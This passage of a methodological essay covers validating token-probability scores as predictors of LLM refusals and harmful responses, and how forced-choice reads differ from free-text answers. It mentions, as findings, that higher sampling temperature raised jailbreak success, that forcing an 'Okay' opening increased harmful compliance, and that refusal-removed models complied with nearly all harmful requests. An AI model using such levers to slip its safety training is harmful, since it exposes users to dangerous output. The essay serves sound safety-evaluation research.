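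Truncation can also make the effect of temperature abrupt. Suppose a model opens with a refusal token 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, and the decoder applies temperature first and then top-p truncation with p = 0.9. At temperature 1, the refusal token alone exceeds 0.9, so the decoder never samples "Sure". At 1.3, the refusal token still has probability 0.906. At 1.4, it has 0.891, so the decoder keeps "Sure" as well, and 11% of replies begin with it.

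This may partly explain a pattern in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested a version of OLMo-3-7B at several temperatures with p = 0.9. At every temperature up to 1.0, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% on one set of prompts and between 5.2% and 6.4% on another. At 1.3, it jumped to 8.3% and 14.1%. This threshold varies by model. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), harmful responses to one set of jailbreak prompts rose sharply above a temperature of 0.8, while changes to top-p and top-k had milder effects.

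A token score calculated from the model's full distribution does not account for truncation during decoding. It can distinguish a compliance opening with a probability of one in a hundred from one with a probability of one in a million, even if the decoder would never pick either. The model may still produce harmful content, because that content can follow a different opening that survives truncation.

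### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding produces one reply per prompt, so the rate of any behaviour on a single prompt is either 0 or 1. In the example, the reply begins with "I" and is probably a refusal. The 2% rate of harmful responses after refusal openings applies to sampled replies and does not determine whether the greedy reply is harmful.

Greedy decoding emits a given string if each of its tokens is the most probable one at its position, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The decoder picks the first token, after which the second is the most probable, and so on to the end. A researcher can check every position in a single pass without generating anything. The check must include the end marker to show that the reply also stops there.

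*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) used this test to find out whether small models acting as agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. Greedy decoding would have written the failing call on none of the test items before the failure, and on 19% of them once the transcript included the call and its error message.

Gumaan also calculated the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls, which often disagreed with the greedy decoding results. For two of the six models, the share was 25% and 30% after the failure, but greedy decoding never reproduced the call. For a third model, the share was 60%, but greedy decoding reproduced the call on only 3% of items. The share excludes every reply that isn't one of the four candidates, and greedy decoding doesn't reproduce a call if any of its tokens isn't the most probable one at its position.

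A string with a total probability above 0.5 always passes the test, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above 0.5. A string can also pass with a much lower total probability. For example, a greedy reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about one in 38,000, so a sampler would hardly ever produce it word for word. Failing the test rules out only one exact wording, and the model may still show the same behaviour in other words.

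The test is exact only for one set of computed probabilities, and these vary slightly with the hardware and software. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and prompt set. Near-ties between the top two tokens caused most of the differences. On one small model, these tokens were exactly tied in BF16 for 30 of the 59 prompts whose outputs differed, whereas the median gap between their logits was about 5.9 for prompts whose outputs matched. A similar problem arises when a server processes several requests together, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes to changes in the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

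In Larsen's greedy runs, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text on all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The labels changed much less often than the wording, on 5.1% of prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen, and some of those changes occurred because the judge labeled identical replies differently. Anyone who uses the exact test should therefore run it in the same number format as the deployed model and report the smallest gap between the top two tokens at any position.

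### Forcing the opening

The most direct way to measure the second factor in the formula is to supply an opening token and let the model continue. For a given prompt, the later probabilities are the same whether a researcher or the decoder chose the token, because the model receives the same text either way.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, wanted more varied solutions to mathematics problems for use in training. For each problem, they ranked the model's possible first tokens by probability, forced one of the top 20, and let the model finish the solution as usual. They skipped blank space and formatting markers, so the first token was typically a word such as "First", "Let" or "To".

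In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma4-31B, the average probability was 0.995 for the top-ranked token and about 3 in 10 million for the twentieth, but the share of correct answers on a set of school-level word problems was almost the same, at 96.66% and 96.63%. In the base version, the share fell from 70.0% to 55.3%. Across nine combinations of instruction-tuned models and problem sets, the share fell by at most 6.3 percentage points between the top-ranked and twentieth tokens, even though the top-ranked token was always at least a thousand times more probable.

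In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, then, the opening was almost certain but had almost no effect on whether the answer was right. Forcing different openings did lead to different kinds of solution, and Kim and No still found this difference after removing the first token from each solution. According to *Beyond the Opening* (2026), the first token can also affect how long a model reasons. An opening can therefore help predict one property of a reply but not another, so a score has to be validated separately for each behaviour.

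Openings can still matter, despite these results. "First" and "Let" are two ways to start the same job, whereas "I'm sorry" is close to a refusal in itself. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing a base version of Olmo-3-7B to begin with "I'm sorry" led it to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, while forcing it to begin with "Okay," led to fewer refusals and more harmful responses. Beginning with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" also raised the model's accuracy in mathematics from 42% to 78%.

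Wang and colleagues then showed that the probability of an opening and its effect can change independently. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a set of training data and retrained the model from an earlier stage. When forced to begin with "Chicken" instead of "Okay", the retrained model reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. Retraining also reduced the probability of "Okay" at that point in the reply about 300,000-fold, from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. A token score would reflect that drop, but accuracy was still 38.3% when the researchers supplied "Okay" themselves.

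A correlation across many prompts is weaker evidence than a forced opening, because the prompt affects both the opening and the rest of the reply. For instance, 50% of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones, but easier problems may simply tend to draw that opening. A request for a bomb recipe may also make both "I" and a refusal likely, even if the "I" doesn't cause the refusal. The score could still predict refusals well on similar prompts, but it would mislead if a change to the model, such as further training, altered the opening but not the refusal, or the reverse.

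The decisive token may also come much later. Bigelow and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5's replies from each token position to see how the likely final answer changed. On one question, the most likely answer was the actor Robin Tunney, which was correct, until it switched abruptly to Mia Sara at the 34th token. In other replies, the switch came at a punctuation mark or a space. An opening-token score averages over these later forks, and models that reason at length before answering have many more of them.

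## How to design a validation study

Testing whether an opening-token score predicts refusals requires generating replies and counting the refusals. Suppose a company's customer-service model sometimes refuses harmless questions. The company wants to find the questions in its log that the model tends to refuse, without generating answers to all of them, so it plans to score each question by the probability that the model's first token begins a refusal. To check whether this works, the company would first fix the claim it is testing, the unit of analysis and the way the score is calculated. It would then sample replies to prompts it did not use to develop the score, under the decoding settings its customers get, and label those replies without looking at the scores.

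### The claim and the unit

The same score can support one claim and not another. If a score is always half the true refusal rate, it ranks prompts perfectly but understates the rates by half. If it is ten percentage points too high for one model and ten too low for another, it still ranks prompts correctly within each model but may put the two models in the wrong order.

| Claim | Unit of analysis | Suitable statistic |
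|---|---|---|
| The score ranks prompts by how often the model refuses them | Prompt | Spearman correlation, AUROC |
| The score predicts the refusal rate | Prompt | Calibration curve, log loss |
| The score ranks models by how often they refuse | Model | Correlation across models, with its interval |
| A change in the score shows that training changed the refusal rate | Intervention | Regression of the change in rate on the change in score |

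The unit of analysis is whatever the claim generalises over, and a study needs many such units. Ten replies from one model to each of 500 prompts make 5,000 replies, but only 500 units for a claim about prompts and one unit for a claim about models.

Researchers also have to decide which behaviour the metric should predict. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content on harmful ones. On one benchmark, the model Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts but still produced unsafe content on 12% of the harmful ones. A metric that perfectly predicted refusals of harmless prompts could therefore be useless for predicting unsafe content.

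### Why the criterion must be the model's output

The criterion is whatever researchers compare the score with. The prompts' labels are a convenient criterion, but a score that is high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones shows only that the model reacts differently to the two kinds of prompt. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", at 0.26. The paper calls "I" a viable proxy for refusal based on this contrast and examples of common refusals. It may well be one, but the contrast doesn't establish that.

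The replies labelled for *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* show that a score can appear to predict refusals well just by separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts and 1.2% of the harmless ones. Since 3,516 of the 11,000 replies were refusals, about half of the prompts must have been harmful. A score of 1 for every harmful prompt and 0 for every harmless one would then have an AUROC of about 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own log-probability score reached only 0.764 on a balanced sample. Yet among the harmful prompts, the simple score is no better than guessing at which ones the model refuses. An AUROC for a mixed set of prompts therefore means little unless researchers also report it separately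 for the harmful and harmless prompts.

A model can also distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and comply with both. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in a model's internal activity. Two models whose developers had removed the refusals complied with 100% and 97% of harmful requests, but their gaps were 4.5 and 5.5 standard deviations, similar to those in ordinary models.

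Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests. *Biomarkers in Gastric Cancer* rated 8 of 17 accuracy studies at high risk of bias because of how they selected patients. Almost all of these compared people with established cancer to healthy volunteers, in one case hospital staff. A test looks better on such extremes than on the doubtful cases for which doctors need it. Similarly, a refusal score may easily separate requests for bomb instructions from requests for banana bread recipes, but the company in the example needs to know which of its customers' ordinary questions the model will refuse. It should test a random sample of those questions.

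If refusals are rare, researchers may prefer a sample with equal numbers of refused and answered prompts. This needn't affect the AUROC, but it does affect predicted rates. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that absolute probabilities can't be obtained when cases and controls come from a population of unknown size. Suppose refusals make up half of the sample but only 10% of real traffic. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal in the sample would then have a 10% chance in real traffic. Researchers who know the true proportions can reweight the sample to correct for this.

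### Freezing the score and generating replies

Before they look at any test reply, researchers should write down everything that affects the score: the token list, the formula, the model version, the chat template and any cutoff. They can tune these on one set of prompts as long as they test on another. Messenger's measure shows the risk of using the same prompts for both. It uses the layer and direction that best separate 16 pairs of prompts, which favours lucky values. The published separation for Llama 3.2 3B is 8.37 standard deviations, but when Messenger resampled the pairs 1,000 times, the middle 95% of the results ran from only 3.64 to 7.95.

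Closely related prompts belong in the same set. If "How do I cancel my order?" is in the development set and "How do I cancel my booking?" is in the test set, the test is hardly independent.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed this procedure strictly to study steering vectors on four models. Raj chose the layer and strength of each intervention on one set of questions, tested them unchanged on another, and did not choose again when an intervention failed. The average gain in the two-way probability of the targeted answer was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, so the result was not an accident of selection. However, both figures come from the same kind of token score, so their agreement is not evidence about free-text replies.

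The replies should come from the model as people use it, with the same system prompt, temperature, truncation and length limit. They should be sampled, because greedy decoding can change even the average rate over many prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. The model answers two thirds of the questions correctly on average at temperature 1, but three quarters at temperature 0.

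Miller also recommends using next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers where possible, because this eliminates sampling noise. That is good advice for a multiple-choice test in which the first token is the whole answer. But following it for refusals means assuming that next-token probabilities predict whether the model actually refuses, which is what a validation study is meant to test.

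Whoever labels the replies should not know the scores or which model or experimental condition produced each reply. The label set should also include categories for garbled text and for replies that hit the length limit, since forcing these into "refusal" or "compliance" would distort both rates.

### How many replies each prompt needs

If the true refusal rate on a prompt is p, the label of each reply (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) has variance p(1 − p). The observed refusal rate over n independent replies has variance p(1 − p)/n. This noise weakens the correlation between the score and the observed rates, even if the score predicts the true rates well.

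Suppose that the true rates on the company's prompts have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the score has a correlation of 0.8 with them. The true rates then have a variance of 0.2² = 0.04, and the mean of p² is 0.04 + 0.2² = 0.08. The average variance of a single label is

E[p(1 − p)] = 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12

The observed rates therefore have a variance of 0.04 + 0.12/n. The noise is unrelated to the score, so it increases the spread of the observed rates without changing their covariance with the score. The expected correlation is approximately

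r<sub>observed</sub> = 0.8 × √[ 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12/n) ]

| Replies per prompt | Noise variance | Share of variance that is real | Expected correlation | Expected correlation for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 25% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 50% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 77% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.0012 | 97% | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Sampling one reply per prompt can limit the correlation that any score can reach. If the limit is 0.50, a researcher who finds a correlation of 0.40 might wrongly dismiss the score as weak. AUROC has a similar limit when researchers calculate it from individual replies. If the model refuses half of the prompts 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, a score equal to each prompt's refusal rate has an AUROC of only 0.70.

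Larsen estimates that labeling each prompt from one reply gives the wrong label for 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three replies for benchmarks and ten for decisions about deployment. These recommendations are for giving each prompt a single label, and estimating how often a prompt produces the behavior takes more replies. At a true rate of 0.2, the standard error is 0.13 with ten replies and 0.04 with 100.

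The amount of noise also depends on the outcome. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models had to think of uses for plastic bottles, and repeated sampling from the same model with the same prompt accounted for between 10.56% and 33.70% of the variance. In the refusal example, the share for single replies is 75%, partly because a yes-or-no label is coarse.

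With a fixed budget, more prompts are often worth more than extra replies to each one. A rough formula for the standard error of a correlation r from N prompts is (1 − r²)/√N. For 1,000 replies, the example gives these standard errors once the researcher has corrected the correlation for sampling noise:

- 500 prompts with 2 replies each: 0.053
- 100 prompts with 10 replies each: 0.058
- 10 prompts with 100 replies each: 0.12

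The figures do not include the uncertainty in the correction. The correction requires at least two replies to some prompts, because noise cannot be separated from real differences with only one yes-or-no reply per prompt.

In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate, without repeated sampling, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a factual question and its probability of getting the answer wrong. They asked every question once with refusal allowed, asked the refused ones again with refusal forbidden, and inferred the correlation from the counts in the resulting two-by-two table. Their statistical model assumes that a refusal happens whenever the probability of refusal passes a cutoff. But a model that samples its replies will sometimes refuse below the cutoff and answer above it, so the estimate is probably too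 close to zero. Validation studies can avoid this assumption by sampling each question repeatedly.

The usual normal approximation is unreliable for rare behaviours. If none of 100 replies shows the behaviour, the approximation gives an interval from zero to zero. An exact calculation gives an upper 95% limit of about 3%, which is the value of p for which (1 − p)<sup>100</sup> = 0.05. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

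### Errors by the judge

A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity, q<sub>1</sub>, is the share of true cases that it catches, and its specificity, q<sub>0</sub>, is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how these relate the true rate θ to the rate that the judge reports:

reported rate = q<sub>1</sub> θ + (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ)

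Solving for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (reported rate + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

For example, suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and correctly passes 97% of the others. If 20% of responses are harmful, the measured rate is 20.4%, which is close enough. If 1% are harmful, the measured rate is 3.9%, and about three quarters of the flagged responses are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also concludes that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare.

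A judge with low sensitivity misses many real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. If such a judge reports a rate of zero, the true rate could be almost any value, and only human labels can narrow the range.

The correction works badly when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

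Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled replies, and those estimates are uncertain too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviews of a paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, it was right about 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. To get a confidence interval, the researchers resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, each time also drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and applying the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for simpler designs and a way to choose the human-labelled sample to narrow it.

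If the judge's error rates are the same on every prompt, they lower a correlation only slightly. In the noise example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity would lower the expected correlation from 0.40 to 0.35 with one reply per prompt, and from 0.79 to 0.78 with 100 replies. Errors that vary with the prompt are a bigger problem, especially if the score has the same errors. For example, if the score counts "I" as a refusal opening and the judge looks for "I cannot", both will misclassify a reply that begins "I cannot recommend this recipe enough" as a refusal, and the score will seem more accurate than it is.

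Some judge models' verdicts are also read from log-probabilities. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) used WildGuard, a model trained to classify requests and replies. They pre-filled the start of its answer with a statement that the request was harmful, stopping where the verdict on refusal was due. They counted a refusal if "yes" had a higher log-probability than "no". This avoided parsing WildGuard's text, but it forces a yes-or-no verdict and needs its own check against human labels. The pre-filled statement suited their harmful test prompts but would be false for harmless ones.

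Using a second judge gives some idea of how much the labels depend on the choice of judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had both Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B label the replies in their audit. On refusals of harmless prompts, the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990, and their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.847. On harmful compliance, the correlation was only 0.356, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. One judge may therefore be enough to validate a refusal score, but whether a score for harmful responses passes could depend on the judge.

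One of the two researchers also checked 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. If each reply had one correct label, these counts could total at most 50, but they total 88. Either the sample included replies on which the judges agreed or the researcher accepted more than one label, so the check doesn't establish which judge is better on disputed replies.

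Even when judges agree closely, results can depend on the cutoff for counting a reply as compliance. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five models on requests for help with seven kinds of wrongdoing. A second judge relabelled 140 replies and agreed closely with the first (kappa = 0.90). Bugaud counted a reply as compliance if the judge rated its harmful guidance at least 3 out of 5. Raising the cutoff to 4 reduced the compliance rate from 14.7% to 1.7% for human trafficking, and from 85.7% to 56.7% for surveillance. The ranking of the seven topics changed much less, so the cutoff matters more for claims about rates than for claims about rankings. The main judge, Gemma 3 27B, was also one of the five models tested, which a validation study should avoid.

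### Statistics for rankings and for rates

To test a claim about ranking, researchers can use the Spearman correlation, which compares the prompts' order by score with their order by realized rate. It suits studies with many replies per prompt, while AUROC also works with one label per prompt. Neither statistic changes if the researcher halves every score or takes its logarithm. Pan and colleagues chose a rank correlation partly because an overall rise in refusals, such as one caused by a more cautious system prompt, should hardly affect it. A rank correlation therefore can't support a claim about rates.

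A calibration curve shows how closely predicted probabilities match realized rates. Researchers group the test prompts by predicted probability and plot each group's average prediction against its realized rate. If a metric predicts refusals well, the model refuses about 30% of the time on prompts with a predicted probability of 0.3. Log loss summarises the errors in one number. It is the average over replies of −ln q, where q is the probability that the prediction gave to what actually happened. On a prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.1, a prediction of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 and a prediction of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.44. Researchers can compare a score's log loss with the loss from predicting the average rate for every prompt. If the score's loss isn't lower, it has no value for predicting rates, even if it ranks prompts fairly well.

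Some token scores, such as a difference between two logits, are not probabilities. Researchers can convert them by fitting a curve on the development prompts:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = a + b × score

Researchers must then freeze the intercept a and slope b before the test. If the score is already the log-odds of a refusal opening, perfect calibration means a is 0 and b is 1. Other values mean the score needs correcting, and the correction may not carry over to another model.

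### Related prompts and pooled models

Prompts that share a template or a topic tend to get similar results, so 500 of them contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. Suppose the 500 prompts are 50 variants of each of ten questions, and the results for any two variants of the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7 times as large as it would be for unrelated prompts, so the 500 prompts estimate the average about as precisely as 32 unrelated ones would.

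Miller found that allowing for groups of related prompts increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on a reading test with several questions per passage, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on a mathematics test that repeats its questions in different languages. One way to allow for these groups is a clustered bootstrap, which redraws whole groups at random instead of single replies and recalculates the statistic each time. Bugaud redrew combinations of model and scenario, each with three replies, and got intervals about 1.4 times as wide as those from treating every reply as independent. These intervals may still be too narrow, and redrawing whole scenarios would be safer, because five combinations share each scenario and differences between scenarios on the same topic accounted for 26% of the variance.

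The other common method is mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of the score while giving each template and prompt its own random shift:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × score + u<sub>template</sub> + v<sub>prompt</sub>

Here β<sub>1</sub> is the increase in the log-odds of refusal for each unit of the score, and u and v account for differences that the score doesn't explain. The regression also estimates how much those differences vary, which matters when using the score on a new template.

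Pooling data from several models can create a correlation that exists in none of them, or hide one that exists in all of them. The table shows an invented example of each case, with three prompts per model.

| Example | Model | Scores | Refusal rates | Correlation within the model | Correlation in the pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 | 0 | 0.95 |
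| Created | B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80, 0.70, 0.80 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Hidden | C | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.45, 0.60, 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden | D | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

With models A and B, the score separates the two models but is useless for ranking prompts within either one. With C and D, it ranks each model's prompts perfectly, but D refuses less than C despite its higher scores. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by first calculating the correlation within each model, then treating the comparison between models as a separate claim.

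That separate claim usually rests on very few units. Messenger compared the separation measure with compliance on 20 harmful prompts in 14 model versions. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was −0.55 (p = 0.043). The Spearman correlation was −0.42 (p = 0.13). The finding is fragile because it is significant by one reasonable measure and not by the other. With 14 models, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation is also wide, from about −0.83 to −0.02. The models aren't independent, since five are versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

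Messenger's published figures also make it possible to check whether the overall correlation comes from pooling different kinds of models. Among the seven base or modified models, the correlation is +0.73, which is in the wrong direction. Among the seven ordinary instruction-tuned models it is −0.56, but removing one Mistral model changes it to 0.04. The overall result comes mainly from the contrast between models that usually refuse and models that usually don't, so it is weak evidence that the measure could rank two ordinary models.

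### Testing whether a score tracks an intervention

Some researchers, including Yang and colleagues, use a token score to measure the effect of an intervention on a model. A high correlation across prompts doesn't justify this use. Suppose a model has refusal scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three prompts, and refuses them at exactly those rates. Further training then teaches it to begin half of its refusals with "Unfortunately", which is not on the token list. The scores fall to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, while the refusal rates stay the same. The correlation across prompts is 1 before and after the training, but anyone who relied on the score would conclude that refusals had halved.

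Clinical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome that matters, such as death. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial reports, requires evidence that patients with a worse surrogate tend to have worse outcomes, and that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. For blood pressure, the second kind of evidence comes from 123 trials. But in a review of surrogates for survival in cancer, only 23% had treatment effects that correlated strongly with the effects on survival. *Evaluation of six months sputum culture conversion as a surrogate endpoint*, a study of tuberculosis treatment, warns that an association between a surrogate and the true endpoint does not make the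 surrogate valid.

The equivalent design for language models treats each intervention as one unit. Researchers would collect a varied set of perhaps 20 or more, including fine-tuned versions, system prompts and steering vectors. They would measure the score and the realized rate on the same prompts before and after each one, and fit

change in rate = α + β × change in score + error

If the score tracks behaviour, the intercept α is near zero, the slope β is clearly different from zero and the errors are small. The main test is to leave out one kind of intervention, fit the line to the rest, and check how well it predicts the effects of the kind left out. The set of interventions should include changes that are likely to make the score inaccurate, such as training that alters only the wording of refusals, and sham changes, such as random steering vectors of the same size as the real ones.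 Researchers should draw many samples from the baseline because every comparison uses it, and a chance error there will shift all the points in the same direction.

Using the same prompts before and after, as Miller recommends for comparisons between models, also reduces the noise. With 200 prompts and ten replies to each, the standard error of the change is 1.4 percentage points when researchers compare prompt by prompt and 2.3 points when they use separate sets of prompts. Both figures are for rates that vary as in the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8 between the true rates before and after.

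Raj's steering study included a small test of this kind. After choosing settings that raised or lowered the two-option score, Raj generated free-text replies to 24 prompts per behaviour, and a judge that didn't know the condition rated them from 0 to 4. For refusal, the average rating was 2.62 without steering, 2.25 with steering away from refusal and 2.51 with steering towards it, so steering towards refusal lowered the rating instead of raising it. The sample is small and Raj didn't check the judge against human ratings, but a score that had held up very well on new multiple-choice questions evidently didn't guarantee the effect in free text. Raj also excluded 12 sets of replies, seven of them cases of steering away from refusal, because at least one reply in each never ended. Steering may have caused the endless replies, so it would be better to count them as a separate outcome.

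### Reporting checklist

A report of a validation study should state:

- the claim, the behaviour and the unit of analysis, and whether the researchers fixed them before the test
- the exact score, including its tokens, formula, model version and chat template
- where the prompts came from, and how the researchers kept related prompts out of both sets at once
- the decoding settings, the number of replies per prompt, and how many replies were garbled or cut off
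- the judge, its rubric and cutoff, whether it was blind to the scores, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample
- the statistic that matches the claim, with an interval that allows for related prompts and the highest value that sampling noise permits
- separate results for each model, and for harmful and harmless prompts
- an upper limit for any behaviour that never occurred
- for claims about interventions, the change in score and the change in rate for every intervention, including those that failed

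## Forced-choice answers compared with free-text answers

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to compare token probabilities with generated text, because a judge can reduce each reply to one letter and check it against the letter with the highest probability. For some chat models, the two letters differ on more than half of the questions, even though the overall test scores differ by only a few points.

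### Reading an answer the model would not have written

A forced read compares only the permitted answer tokens, however unlikely they are. Suppose a survey question has options A to D, and a chat model gives these probabilities to the opening token:

| "A" | "B" | "C" | "D" | "Sure" | "Based" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The forced-choice answer is C, which has half of the probability on the four letters. But the letters total only 0.08, so 92% of sampled replies would open in some other way. If 70% of the replies that open with "Sure" or "Based" choose B, and those that open with "I" are refusals, the model answers B about 44% of the time, refuses 30% of the time, and answers C at most 23% of the time.

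Chat models open like this because their developers train them for conversation. A preamble such as "Based on the information provided" comes before the choice, and "I" may begin "I don't have personal opinions", a common reply to political questions. On technical questions, a model may work through the problem before giving a letter, and that reasoning can affect which letter it gives.

The total probability of the permitted tokens, here 0.08, is the answer-first rate for replies sampled at temperature 1. For greedy decoding, researchers report the share of prompts on which a permitted token is the most likely token. Both versions need one forward pass and no labels. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, calculated a similar quantity, the probability that a model replies with a valid number and nothing else. For instruction-tuned models, this probability ranged from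 0.211 to almost 1 in the conditions included in the analysis, but was below 0.0001 in one of the excluded conditions.

Researchers who use forced reads know that the model might have written something else before the letter. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) argues that the relative probabilities of the letters are still meaningful if the model is reasonably good at following instructions. In the example, this assumes that C would also be more probable than B after "Sure! I would answer". That assumption is not mathematically guaranteed, so it needs testing.

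### Chat models on surveys and exams

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption on six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, and the MMLU exam questions, which cover 57 subjects. They gave the models each question ten times, with the options in different orders, and generated replies by greedy decoding. A classifier identified which option each reply chose. On survey replies, the classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with 55% for a simple search for an option letter.

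On the survey questions, the forced-choice answer differed from the free-text answer 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% of the time for the 70B version. Refusals were a major cause. Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the questions, the highest rate of any model, while the 70B version refused fewer than 10%. Even if every refusal by the 7B model caused a mismatch, its two answers would have differed for some other reason on about 15% of the questions.

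Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between forced-choice and free-text answers for five of the six models but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample question with the answer "C" worked less well. With that sample in the prompt, Llama 2 70B's forced-choice answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% under the instruction to start with a letter. Its free-text answers were spread more evenly, so the sample had distorted the letter probabilities much more than the answers the model wrote.

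The results on MMLU show how little of the mismatch appears in an overall score:

| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of forced reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
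| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave different answers to more than half of the questions, yet their scores were only six points apart. A disagreement doesn't affect the gap in scores when both answers are wrong, and disagreements offset each other when each method is right on a question that the other gets wrong.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, that Llama 2 7B refused to answer all 895 MMLU questions on "moral scenarios". Forced-choice scoring assigns a letter to each of these questions anyway, and about a quarter of those letters would be correct by chance.

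The follow-up mainly tested which kind of answer is more stable when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The researchers introduced typos, swapped words and reordered the options, then measured the entropy of each model's answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they reordered the options, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.04 for forced-choice answers and 0.68 for free-text answers. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, whose forced-choice answers matched its free-text answers more often than those of the other three models did, both figures were 0.52.

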